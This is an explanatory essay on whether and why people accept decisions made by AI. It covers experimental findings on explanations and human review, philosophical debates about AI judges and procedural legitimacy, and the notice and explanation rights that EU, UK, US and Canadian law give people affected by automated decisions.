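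Explanations seem less effective in the hiring experiment than in Henning and Langenbach's, where individual reasons removed most of the gap between human and AI decisions. For job seekers, an explanation had less than half the effect of a human decision-maker, and it did not reduce the human's advantage. This is probably because they saw only the words "meaningful explanation", whereas Henning and Langenbach's German participants read the actual reasons. Job seekers also compared two systems side by side, which tends to make people less favourable to AI.

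Whether people go along with AI decisions is a poor guide to whether they consider them legitimate. On five-point scales, the job seekers' intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24, while their belief that such hiring is legitimate averaged 2.85. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but still intended to apply. An employer that removes the right to appeal may therefore see no drop in applications, even if applicants consider its hiring less legitimate.

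### Accepting a lost vote

Political scientists call it *losers' consent* when people accept a decision that did not go their way. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether an AI tool could strengthen it. The AI interviewed people about their experiences, predicted their views and displayed them to others as part of a collective vote, but it did not make the decision.

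The 181 US participants voted on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic applicants. Fulay and colleagues randomly varied whether participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with the AI beforehand, and whether they could explore a display of other people's predicted positions. The display included recordings of people describing relevant experiences, such as staff shortages at a hospital. Everyone then learned that all three votes had gone against them.

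Among participants who had not taken the interview, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the result rose by 0.34, though this estimate was less certain (*p* = 0.06). The display had no detectable effect on support for the policies, so it apparently made it easier for people to accept a result they still disagreed with.

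The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations among those who saw no display. This result, like those for the hearings in Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's experiments, suggests that speaking to a machine can have some value to people. But the interview didn't detectably raise trust, and it weakened the effect of the display. The display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had the interview, compared with 0.71 among those who didn't.

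Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more invested, and so more annoyed when they lost. One interviewed participant said of a favourable result that "they must have listened", but would not have felt heard if the vote had failed. This runs counter to the fair-process effect, in which having a say makes people less disappointed by an unfavourable result. If Ben's employer has an AI interview him about his work and then pays him €400 anyway, he may be angrier than if he had not been interviewed.

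The votes were also simulated. Fulay and colleagues selected which people the display showed so that it matched the announced result. Participants saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them about the higher minimum wage. This let the researchers study losing under comparable conditions, but trust rose in decisions that no real majority had made. An organisation could use the same display to make a false majority convincing.

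### Remedies that change only the presentation

Some remedies change only how people see the algorithm, not the decision or the procedure. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23, about as large as the average aversion Zehnle and colleagues found, although the estimates come from different sets of experiments. By the conversion used for the pooled estimates, an effect of this size would raise approval of the AI's bonus split from 55% to about 64%, slightly above the 62% approval of the manager's split.

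Changing the context in which people deal with the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and of describing the task as more objective. Neither approach makes a decision more accurate or gives anyone a way to contest it. Describing a bonus as an objective calculation could mislead employees if the bonus depends on contestable judgements about their work.

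Almost all the evidence on explanations, hearings and human review comes from imagined cases or short online tasks, and evaluations of working systems add little. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in the justice system, found many measurements of efficiency and task performance but few of fairness, comprehension or procedural legitimacy. A court that introduced explanations and human review could find that cases move faster and still not know whether defendants accept the rulings or whether reviewers catch mistakes.

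## Is an AI's authorship a good reason to accept a decision less?

People who accept a decision less because an AI made it may be mistaken, or they may be responding to something that matters about how it was reached. Suppose Anna and Ben have equal claims to their employer's last parking space. If a manager tosses a coin and Anna wins, Ben has no complaint, but he does if the manager gives Anna the space because she is a friend, even though the result is the same.

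In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished *imperfect procedural justice* from *pure procedural justice*. A criminal trial is imperfect because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and the jury can get it wrong. Pure procedural justice applies to a fair lottery, where nobody is the rightful winner before the draw and the draw itself makes the result fair. Rawls added that someone has to actually hold the draw. Giving the prize to a friend isn't fair merely because a draw might have had the same result.

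If a decision has a right answer that doesn't depend on the procedure, who decides matters mainly because some decision-makers find that answer more often than others. But the same allocation can be fair under one procedure and unfair under another if the procedure is what makes the result fair.

Many allocations have a right answer for some places and a tie for the rest. Suppose a city has 20 daycare places and 100 applicants. Its rules give priority to 15 children, and another 30 have equal claims to the remaining 5 places, so each of those 30 should have a one-in-six chance. An AI might instead break the tie using some irrelevant pattern in its data, such as how parents filled in the form. It could pick the same five children as a draw, but the other 25 would never have had a chance. An official who chose five children on a whim would treat them just as badly, while software that ran a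 proper draw would treat them fairly. The parents' complaint should therefore depend on the procedure, and knowing that an AI decided is only a clue to what the procedure was.

Bonuses differ in the same way. A bonus set at a fixed percentage of sales has one correct amount, but there is no agreed standard for setting one based on "contribution to the team."

### The argument that it is a bias

The argument for calling the disclosure effect a bias is that a decision deserves approval for its merits, and two decisions with the same content have the same merits. Someone who approves of one and not the other must therefore be responding to something irrelevant.

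The argument that authorship shouldn't matter is strongest where a right answer exists and the AI is known to find it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reports that Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for identifying defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and returned to human decisions, which found defective pipes far less often. Whether a pipe is defective doesn't depend on who identifies it, and the change left residents with more undetected defective pipes.

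Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, extends this reasoning to courts. He proposes a competition between a computer program and, say, ten average human performers, judged by a panel of experts who don't know which work is the computer's. He would consider the program good enough for the job if it did at least as well as the average human. For judges, the test would be whether their written opinions persuade the panel. Volokh asks how an expert who keeps finding a program's judgments correct could still call it a bad judge.

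Volokh applies the same test to the objection that software can't really follow rules. He compares two hypothetical AI judges. Hal works from coded legal rules, while Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. If Robby's opinions persuade the experts more often, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal. He answers the worry about compassion similarly, arguing that courts need compassionate judgments and that a panel can look for those without asking whether the judge feels anything.

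Volokh's proposal depends on persuasive opinions tending to be correct. His AI judge would choose the result for which it could write the most persuasive opinion, and he accepts that the opinion might not describe how the program reached that result. But people can be persuaded of bad conclusions. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, chatbots steered many people towards the strictly worse of two funds. Legal experts are harder to mislead about law than ordinary investors are about funds, but as programs get better at persuading them, their agreement becomes weaker evidence that a decision is correct. Volokh would use a different test for findings of fact.

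Experts may also disagree about what makes a better judge. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* covers a lecture on the subject by the legal scholar Eric Posner, who found with a co-author that a language model followed the law more accurately than human judges deciding the same cases. A panel that values strict application of the law would prefer the model, but one that wants judges to bend the law for a sympathetic party might not.

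A blind comparison of single decisions also can't detect what happens when one system makes a great many of them. Suppose ten employers each have a 50% chance of rejecting a borderline applicant. If ten managers decide independently, the chance that all of them reject her is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

If all ten employers use the same AI and it gives the same answer each time, the applicant has a 50% chance of being rejected by all ten. That is about 500 times the chance if the employers decided independently, although each employer's decision looks exactly as good as before. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, makes a related point about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The head of the company behind it could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers which definition of fairness to use.

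Finally, an AI can be competent to decide without having the right to, as Volokh recognizes. He thinks AI judges in the United States would generally need a constitutional amendment, and that such a large change should have support well beyond a simple majority. Lazar argues that anyone who exercises power over others should be able to answer three questions: whether they use it for good ends, whether they use it in the right way, and whether they have the right to use it. The bias argument addresses only the first. The other two are the subject of *procedural legitimacy*, the theory of what makes a way of deciding acceptable apart from its results.

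### Someone who has to answer for the decision

People can reasonably want a decision-maker to answer for its decisions. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) defines one party as accountable to another for its conduct if it has to justify that conduct and may face a sanction when the justification is inadequate. Under this definition, an accountable bank that uses an algorithm to refuse a loan would have to explain how the system works and why it suits the purpose. If the customer rejected the explanation, the bank might have to reconsider the application or pay a penalty.

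Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that individuals are owed explanations because they need them to look after their own interests. Ben needs to know more than the amount of his bonus to dispute it now or plan his work differently next year. He could do both if he learned that the AI counted the projects he completed but not the colleagues he trained.

An employer can reply that this is no objection to AI authorship. Software can't be fined or dismissed, but the company that uses it can be held to account, as it can for a mistake in a spreadsheet. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on existing legal protections against official decisions. With such a right, Ben might be better able to challenge a decision than an employee whose manager refuses to discuss bonuses.

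The reply works only if the person who answers for the decision knows why it was made. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for an AI tool to read the transcripts and documents from unemployment-benefit hearings, recommend a ruling and supply the analysis. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign it if they agreed. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. In five minutes a referee might check that the ruling reads well, but could hardly weigh the evidence from a contested hearing. The claimant could then get reasons that nobody had acted on, and the referee could do little more than repeat them.

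Even honest reasons may not satisfy the person who receives them. Binns mentions online lenders that look at how fast applicants scroll through a website, or whether they use capital letters correctly, because these habits correlate with repayment. The lender may consider the correlation sufficient, while the applicant thinks only financial conduct should count. Binns warns that if the lender's standards always decide the matter, accountability can become a "rubber stamp" that gives the system superficial legitimacy, but if the applicant's always do, anyone can veto even the most accurate and careful system.

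Binns's solution is *public reason*, the idea that those who exercise power must justify it by principles that all reasonable people can share. In the usual example, even if the Pope knew God's will, that would not justify coercing atheists on Catholic grounds. Likewise, a lender would have to justify using scrolling speed by appealing to something like equal opportunity or widely accepted science, and "our model found it" would not be enough.

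Shared principles may not produce agreement, because two people who both believe in equal opportunity can still disagree about whether using scrolling speed violates it. Lazar thinks it matters more that the reasons are on public record, so that people can object to them. The demands for shared principles and for public reasons apply to humans too. For example, a loan officer who refuses applicants on a gut feeling hasn't given a public reason.

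### Should we ask more of algorithms than of people?

Zerilli and colleagues argued in a 2019 article that demanding more transparency from algorithms than we accept from one another is a double standard, because human reasoning is itself largely hidden. A manager who explains a bonus gives beliefs and reasons, not a description of what happened in their brain. On this view, we should expect the same kind of explanation for an algorithm's decision, but not a full account of the algorithm's inner workings.

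Huq agrees that humans and machines are about equally opaque. He points out that a defendant without legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as any algorithm. But Lazar rejects the idea that human opacity excuses AI, and he holds human and AI decisions to the same demanding standard. An institution can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike and who authorised the decision, without knowing anyone's private thoughts. He thinks developers can already supply much of this for AI systems if they don't hide it behind trade secrecy.

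Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard, arguing that some situations, such as automated transport, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Two reasons support extending their conclusion to bonuses and loans. First, people have a lifetime's experience of other people's mistakes, so Ben can guess that a tired or jealous manager might misjudge him, but he has no such experience of an AI's mistakes. Second, an AI's mistakes may affect every employee instead of one team.

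An AI can also be easier to examine than a human judge. Volokh suggests giving an AI judge the same case twice, changing only a witness's race or sex, and making it forget the first version before it decides the second. No one can do that with a human judge. Requiring a test only of software is not a sign of prejudice if the test is easy to run on software and impossible to run on people.

Holding an AI to a higher standard than humans is hard to defend when it keeps a worse procedure in place. An employer that rejected an AI for failing a demanding transparency test, and then let managers set bonuses without giving reasons, would leave its employees with less information than before. But human flaws don't show that an AI would be an improvement, so the human procedure has to be compared with what the AI actually does. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise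 arguments that infer AI would be better because humans are flawed, since decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

### Judged by someone who could be in your place

Some objections to AI judges apply however transparent the AI is. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that in a democracy, those who judge should be able to be judged in the same way. A juror who convicts someone today could be a defendant next year. This *role-reversibility* makes judgment a form of self-rule, and no AI takes part in it, because no AI can be put on trial. The paper concludes that a legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. The argument is meant to hold even if machines produce better results by every measure.

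*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that a system with AI judges might serve those ends in other ways. For example, a human judge who could face the same punishment has a reason to be careful and not to be cruel. An AI might not need that reason if its designers had limited the punishments it could impose and tested how it used them.

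Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Volokh would presumably answer that a program can learn to reduce sentences in the cases where people consider mercy fitting. Whether that would be mercy depends on whether mercy is a kind of result or something one person grants another. Huq doubts that the hope for mercy is a strong basis for a right to a human judge, because mercy is usually understood as discretionary, so nobody is entitled to it.

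Role-reversibility is also rarer than the jury example suggests. It applies loosely at work, since Anna's manager probably has a superior who sets the manager's own bonus. It hardly applies to an official who decides where refugees may live, because that official will almost certainly never be a refugee. People who object to an AI making that decision need a reason other than role-reversibility.

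People may have a good reason to accept an AI's decision less if only some people get human decisions. Levesque (2024) calls this "analog privilege" and uses legal services and online content moderation as case studies. Well-off clients can pay for human lawyers while others rely on automated approximations, and platforms reserve human review for a select few users. If Ben's company let managers argue for their own bonuses before a committee but used software to decide everyone else's, Ben could infer from "an AI decided" that the company ranked him below the managers. He would then resent the unequal treatment, which the company could end by using the same process for everyone, with or without AI.

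### Who gave the AI the right to decide?

Philosophers have long argued against *epistocracy*, rule by those who know best, on the grounds that being right doesn't by itself give anyone authority over others. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* adapts this argument to *algocracy*, his word for government that relies on algorithms. He argues that if public decisions come from systems that people can't follow or take part in, the decisions lose legitimacy even when they are good ones. He considers whether societies could resist such systems or adapt to them, and doubts that either would work without sacrificing other things people value. Volkov's *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) treats Danaher's argument as the leading attempt to justify the common intuition that rule by algorithm would be illegitimate.

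A defender of AI can answer that people could participate earlier, when they make the rules. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new democratic republic whose human legislators write the laws and whose state-run language model, Judge.AI, applies them. Citizens can also ask the model for advisory opinions before they act. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who believe judges should apply the words of a law as written, ought to welcome it. At work, employees could negotiate the bonus rules and then ask the software in January what a given project would earn them, which few managers can tell them with the same certainty.

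This answer assumes that applying a rule adds nothing to it. But "contribution to the team" leaves open whether a rescued project counts for more than a trained colleague, and whoever designs or instructs the AI has to decide that. Lazar observes that governments often hire subcontractors to build such systems, even though they have no authority to adapt the law. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay supposed welfare debts. It calculated the debts from averaged income, which it should not have done. People who vote on rules haven't necessarily agreed to how software applies those rules.

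Lazar's own argument is based on *publicity*, the requirement that reasonably competent members of a community be able to find out whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, informs them privately and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, the constable can't prove the appointment, so the passer-by has no reason to obey. The town failed to give the constables authority because it appointed them in secret.

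Unlike Vredenburgh, Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the community, and only partly to the person affected. They must therefore be able to show how the system works, what rules and data it uses, and who authorised it, but they needn't explain every decision in detail. On this account, an AI's authorship counts against a decision only when it prevents officials from showing these things. A critic could object that a government may be legitimate even if ordinary citizens can't tell that it is, in which case publicity is a safeguard and not part of legitimacy itself.

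Another objection is that accuracy matters more than explanations. Most patients would choose a treatment that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine is special because trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. These conditions often fail when institutions use AI to exercise power. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts another arrest, nobody can check what the defendant would have done if released. Ben's case may not meet the conditions either, since his employer keeps whatever the AI doesn't pay him.

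Lazar's standards are strictest when the stakes are high and the decision-maker governs people, as a state does. A university that uses an algorithm to assign presentation topics owes its students much less than a court owes a defendant.

### Would a right to a human decision help?

Even if these arguments justify preferring a human decision-maker, whether people should have a legal right to one is a separate question. Huq considers four grounds for such a right: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the decision-maker's reasoning, and wider effects on society. He finds that none of them supports a general right.

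Huq argues that human review should be judged by how many mistakes the whole system makes, because reviewers also overturn correct decisions. He therefore thinks a single rescued applicant is the wrong measure. His example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into it. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple non-computerised algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges then rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Several studies also found that when professionals overrode risk scores, predictions of reoffending became less accurate.

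Huq also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. A benefits applicant may have to reveal personal failings to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry and may dislike the applicant, and some people would rather tell a machine. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would require at least that the system not rely on flawed data and that it meet common industry standards. He limits this right to tasks that suit machines, and in 2020 he excluded decisions with an ethical component.

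His conclusion is about legal rights, which place burdens on everyone, so a reason can be too weak to support a right and still be a good reason to accept a decision less. Ben may reasonably approve of his bonus somewhat less because no person considered his work, even if the law shouldn't force his employer to have someone consider it.

Huq suspects that the remaining demand for a human decision-maker may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and that the next generation may find machine decisions ordinary. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may one day call for AI to make government decisions. Volokh cites polls in which 26% of Americans approved of in vitro fertilisation in 1969 and 60% did in 1978. But a change in opinion doesn't show which opinion was right. People may get used to a practice because their fears proved groundless, or because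 they no longer expect anything better.

### Why acceptance does not prove a right to decide

The psychologist Tom Tyler and his colleagues found that people are more willing to accept the decisions of police officers and judges when they think these officials treat them fairly and when they trust their motives. Huq notes that Nagin and Telep (2017) challenged the evidence that fair treatment leads people to obey the law. Even if Tyler is right, his finding concerns perceived legitimacy, so it can help an authority gain consent but can't establish whether the authority deserves it.

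Sham procedures can make a decision seem fairer without giving anyone a better claim to make it. In the experiments on explanations and human review, an empty mention of "applicable regulations" and a judge's cursory look at an algorithm's advice both had this effect. If consent were all that mattered, a convincing pretence would be as legitimate as a real hearing.

Admiration for technology can have the same effect without anyone pretending. An audience member at one of Volokh's talks worried that AI judges would seem objective even if they reflected the assumptions of their designers or their data. Volokh doubts this will happen and would respond by warning the public. He notes that human judges can also get undeserved credit, citing the argument that robes and grand courtrooms hide arbitrary decisions. Disclosing an AI's role could therefore raise approval, as crediting an algorithm did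 among the warehouse workers, without giving an institution any better right to use the AI.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) ties the two kinds of legitimacy more closely together. It holds that power is legitimate only if the people subject to it can recognise it as rightfully exercised, and calls opacity a "legitimacy defect" however accurate the system is. This test depends on what people are able to recognise, so whether they actually accept a procedure doesn't settle whether it is legitimate. They may accept a secret procedure because they like its results, without recognising anything about how it works, or reject an open and well-authorised one because they dislike computers.

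### Three tests for a loss of approval

These arguments give a way to judge lower approval of an AI's decision, which is to ask what should change it. People who approve less because they infer that the AI decides worse should change their minds when they see good evidence of its accuracy. Others may approve less because the procedure lacks something they are owed, such as reasons, a hearing or someone accountable for the result, and supplying it should restore their approval. If neither works, their lower approval reflects either a prejudice or a basic objection to being ruled by a machine.

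Suppose that Ben's group approves of the bonus split 7 percentage points less than Anna's. New groups learn that the AI and the managers have equally good records, or get the same genuine hearing and reasons from both, or get all of these. The invented gaps between AI and manager might then be:

| | No hearing or reasons | Genuine hearing and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| No information about accuracy | 7 points | 3 points |
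| Equally good records | 4 points | 1 point |

The records remove 3 points when there is no hearing and 2 when there is one, perhaps because a hearing also reassures people about accuracy. So doubts about quality account for 2 to 3 points and the missing procedure for 3 to 4, depending on whether the employer supplies the records or the hearing first. One point remains when the employer supplies both.

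If the gap in acceptance persists after people see good evidence, they may simply not believe the evidence, and they may be right not to if the employer produced it. The gap may also close for a bad reason, such as people mistaking a signature for a real review. The test therefore requires true evidence and real procedures, and researchers have to check that participants understood both.

Telling prejudice from a basic objection to being ruled by machines is harder, because better records or hearings shouldn't remove either. But someone with the basic objection should object more to an AI that sets prison sentences than to one that assigns presentation topics. They should also object when the AI rules in their favour, and when a manager signs its decision without reading it. Someone who objects only after losing, or who stops objecting when the same software is called something else, doesn't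 hold the basic objection.

People can reasonably disagree about the basic objection. Ben may believe that only a person should judge the worth of his work, while Anna sees nothing wrong with software doing it, and an accuracy test can't show which of them is right. Their employer could have a person decide for those who want one, as long as that person really decides. If it doesn't, it would need a fair way for employees to decide together whether software may set their pay, such as a vote, which Ben might lose.

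## What does the law require people to be told?

Suppose Ben applies for a job at another company, and software scores his application and rejects it without anyone reading it. Whether the company has to tell him about the software depends on where he applied and, in the European Union, partly on when the software first went on sale.

EU law has separate rules for telling people that they are talking to an AI, telling them that an AI helped make a decision about them, and explaining that decision. As of December 2026, some of these rules do not yet apply.

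### Talking to an AI and being judged by one

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, seems to cover Ben. It requires companies that supply AI systems to make sure people know when they are interacting with one, unless it is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

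But the duty covers only systems that hold a direct, two-way exchange with a person. If a chatbot had interviewed Ben, the law would require that he know it was a chatbot. An online form that only collects his answers and passes them to a scoring program doesn't count, and the Commission excludes systems that work only in the background. So the duty doesn't apply to most of the software that sets bonuses, scores loans or sorts applications.

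Article 50 also requires suppliers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that other software can detect them. Suppliers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Organisations must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish on matters of public interest without human review. Ben's rejection email was private and not published, so he would probably see no label even if an AI wrote it.

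### Notice that an AI helped to decide

The duty that fits Ben's case is in Article 26. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including those listed in the Act's Annex III. The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* says organisations that use a listed system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that they are subject to it. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

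Article 26 of the EU AI Act doesn't entitle a job applicant to reasons, set a deadline for notifying them, or require the company to state how much the AI contributed. A company whose software rejected the applicant outright could therefore send the same notice as one whose recruiter had only glanced at an AI score. In most labelling experiments, researchers tell participants that an AI made the decision, so the results may not apply to a notice this vague.

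Ben can't rely on Article 26 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, moved the start date for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, without changing the wording of Article 26. The date was moved because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

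Even then, the duty will take effect gradually. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, this exemption applies to the type and model, so later copies of an unchanged product are exempt too. A company that installs an unchanged 2026 recruitment program in 2029 would apparently owe Ben no notice under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed significantly.

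For some years, an applicant who receives no notice won't be able to conclude that a person made the decision, and the rule is unlikely to raise approval of unlabelled decisions.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision affecting them on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Systems used as safety components of critical infrastructure are exempt.

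It is doubtful that anyone can use this right in December 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* both give its start date as 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems on the Annex III list as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

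Ben could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The exemption for older systems makes this argument hard to defend. Every system in use today reached the market before December 2027, and under the wording of Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to its users only if someone redesigns it after that date. The narrower reading therefore looks stronger, although a court could give weight to the fact that lawmakers moved the date of Article 26 but not that of Article 86. In practice, Ben may not know that there is anything to ask about, because the AI Act doesn't oblige the company to tell him about the AI until Article 26 applies.

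Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, interprets this to mean that Article 86 does not apply when the EU's data protection law entitles someone to an explanation. AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to have limited practical impact for that reason. It mainly adds coverage of decisions that a person makes with an AI's help.

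### The older right in data protection law

For now, Ben's best claim in the EU comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

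Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to tell people about such decisions in advance, usually in a privacy notice, and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later. The company that rejected Ben should therefore have told him about automated rejection when he applied, and he can now ask how it worked in his case.

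In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a person approve each one, as a recruiter might with rejections. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get the score explained, because the lender couldn't explain it and the agency wouldn't have to.

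The same reasoning applies to recruitment. If recruiters reject nearly everyone who scores below 60, the score may count as the decision even though a person clicks the button. If they regularly invite low scorers to interview, it probably doesn't, and Ben would then have no right under Article 22. He may find it hard to learn which happened.

A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), settled how much the organisation has to explain. According to BEUC, an algorithm had rated a woman as too financially unreliable for a phone contract, and the company refused to explain the decision, citing trade secrets. The Court required an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Showing how different personal data would have changed the outcome may be enough, but handing over a formula isn't. If the company claims a trade secret, it must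 give the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

Ben might learn, for example, that the program rejected him because of a two-year gap in his work history and would have passed him without it. Some letters in Henning and Langenbach's experiment gave reasons like this.

The AI Omnibus leaves these GDPR rights in place. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate bill in November 2025.

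### American states and cities

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to notify job candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using an automated hiring tool to assess them. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. Employers must also have a recent independent bias audit of the tool and publish a summary of it.

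The law doesn't entitle Ben to the reasons for his rejection. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define that narrowly. The law may not cover an employer that gives the score no more weight than any other factor.

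Illinois law applies more broadly but requires employers to disclose less. An amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal or the terms of employment. It would cover Ben's bonus as well as his application. The legislature left the timing and form of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights. Ben would learn that the company uses AI, but the amendment gives him no right to an explanation or a human review.

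California's rules come closer to the European model. Regulations adopted in 2025 under the state's consumer privacy law cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in significant decisions. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to notify people beforehand, describing how the technology works and what rights they have, and explain its logic and the result to anyone who asks. People can generally opt out, but a business can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead, and some hiring tools are exempt from the opt-out if they work as intended and don't discriminate unlawfully.

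### The United Kingdom and Canada

Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU and then loosened them. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, an employer no longer needs one of the three narrow grounds in Article 22 to automate a decision, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. In return, it must give Ben information about the decision and let him make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rights apply when a significant decision had no "meaningful human involvement", so Ben should still have them if someone signed off on the decision without looking at his application.

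Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, not private companies, so Ben would get nothing from it if he applied to a Canadian retailer. If a federal department had rejected him using an automated system that the directive covers, the department would have to give notice beforehand, explain how and why it reached the decision, and tell him how to challenge it. The details depend on an impact assessment, and a human must make the final decision in high-impact cases. The directive also applies to systems that only assist an official.

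| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What triggers it | When people are told | Notice or reasons | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Applies | Direct interaction with an AI | At the start of the interaction | Notice | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | From December 2027 for Annex III systems | A listed high-risk system makes or assists a decision | Workers before use; no time set for others | Notice | Oversight by staff, but no individual right to review |
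| AI Act, Article 86 | In force on paper, practical effect doubtful | Significant adverse decision based on such a system | After the decision, on request | Reasons | No |
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Applies | Significant decision made solely by automated means | Before, and again on request | Both | Yes, if based on contract or consent |
| New York City | Applies | Hiring tool that substantially assists or replaces judgement | At least ten business days before use | Notice with criteria | May request an alternative |
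| Illinois | Applies | AI used in employment decisions | Left to state rules | Notice | No |
| California | Compliance due 1 January 2027 | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Before, and again on request | Both | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions |
| United Kingdom | Applies | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Before, and about the decision itself | Both | Yes |
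| Canada | Applies to federal departments | System makes or assists an administrative decision | Before and after | Both, scaled to impact | Recourse; human final decision at high impact |

### What the notice is for

Most of these laws are meant to let people challenge a decision. The law firm Steptoe describes the explanation under Article 86 as a foundation for exercising other rights, and Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) says people often need it before they can claim compensation or go to court. The Illinois notice requirement is part of an anti-discrimination law, and presumably helps applicants recognise when they may have a claim.

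A label saying only that software rejected him doesn't tell Ben what to dispute, but it can prompt him to ask why. The preamble to the AI Act states that a notice under Article 26 should also mention the right to an explanation. BEUC wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons if they refuse to explain. Applicants could then take a suspicious explanation to the authority that enforces the Act.

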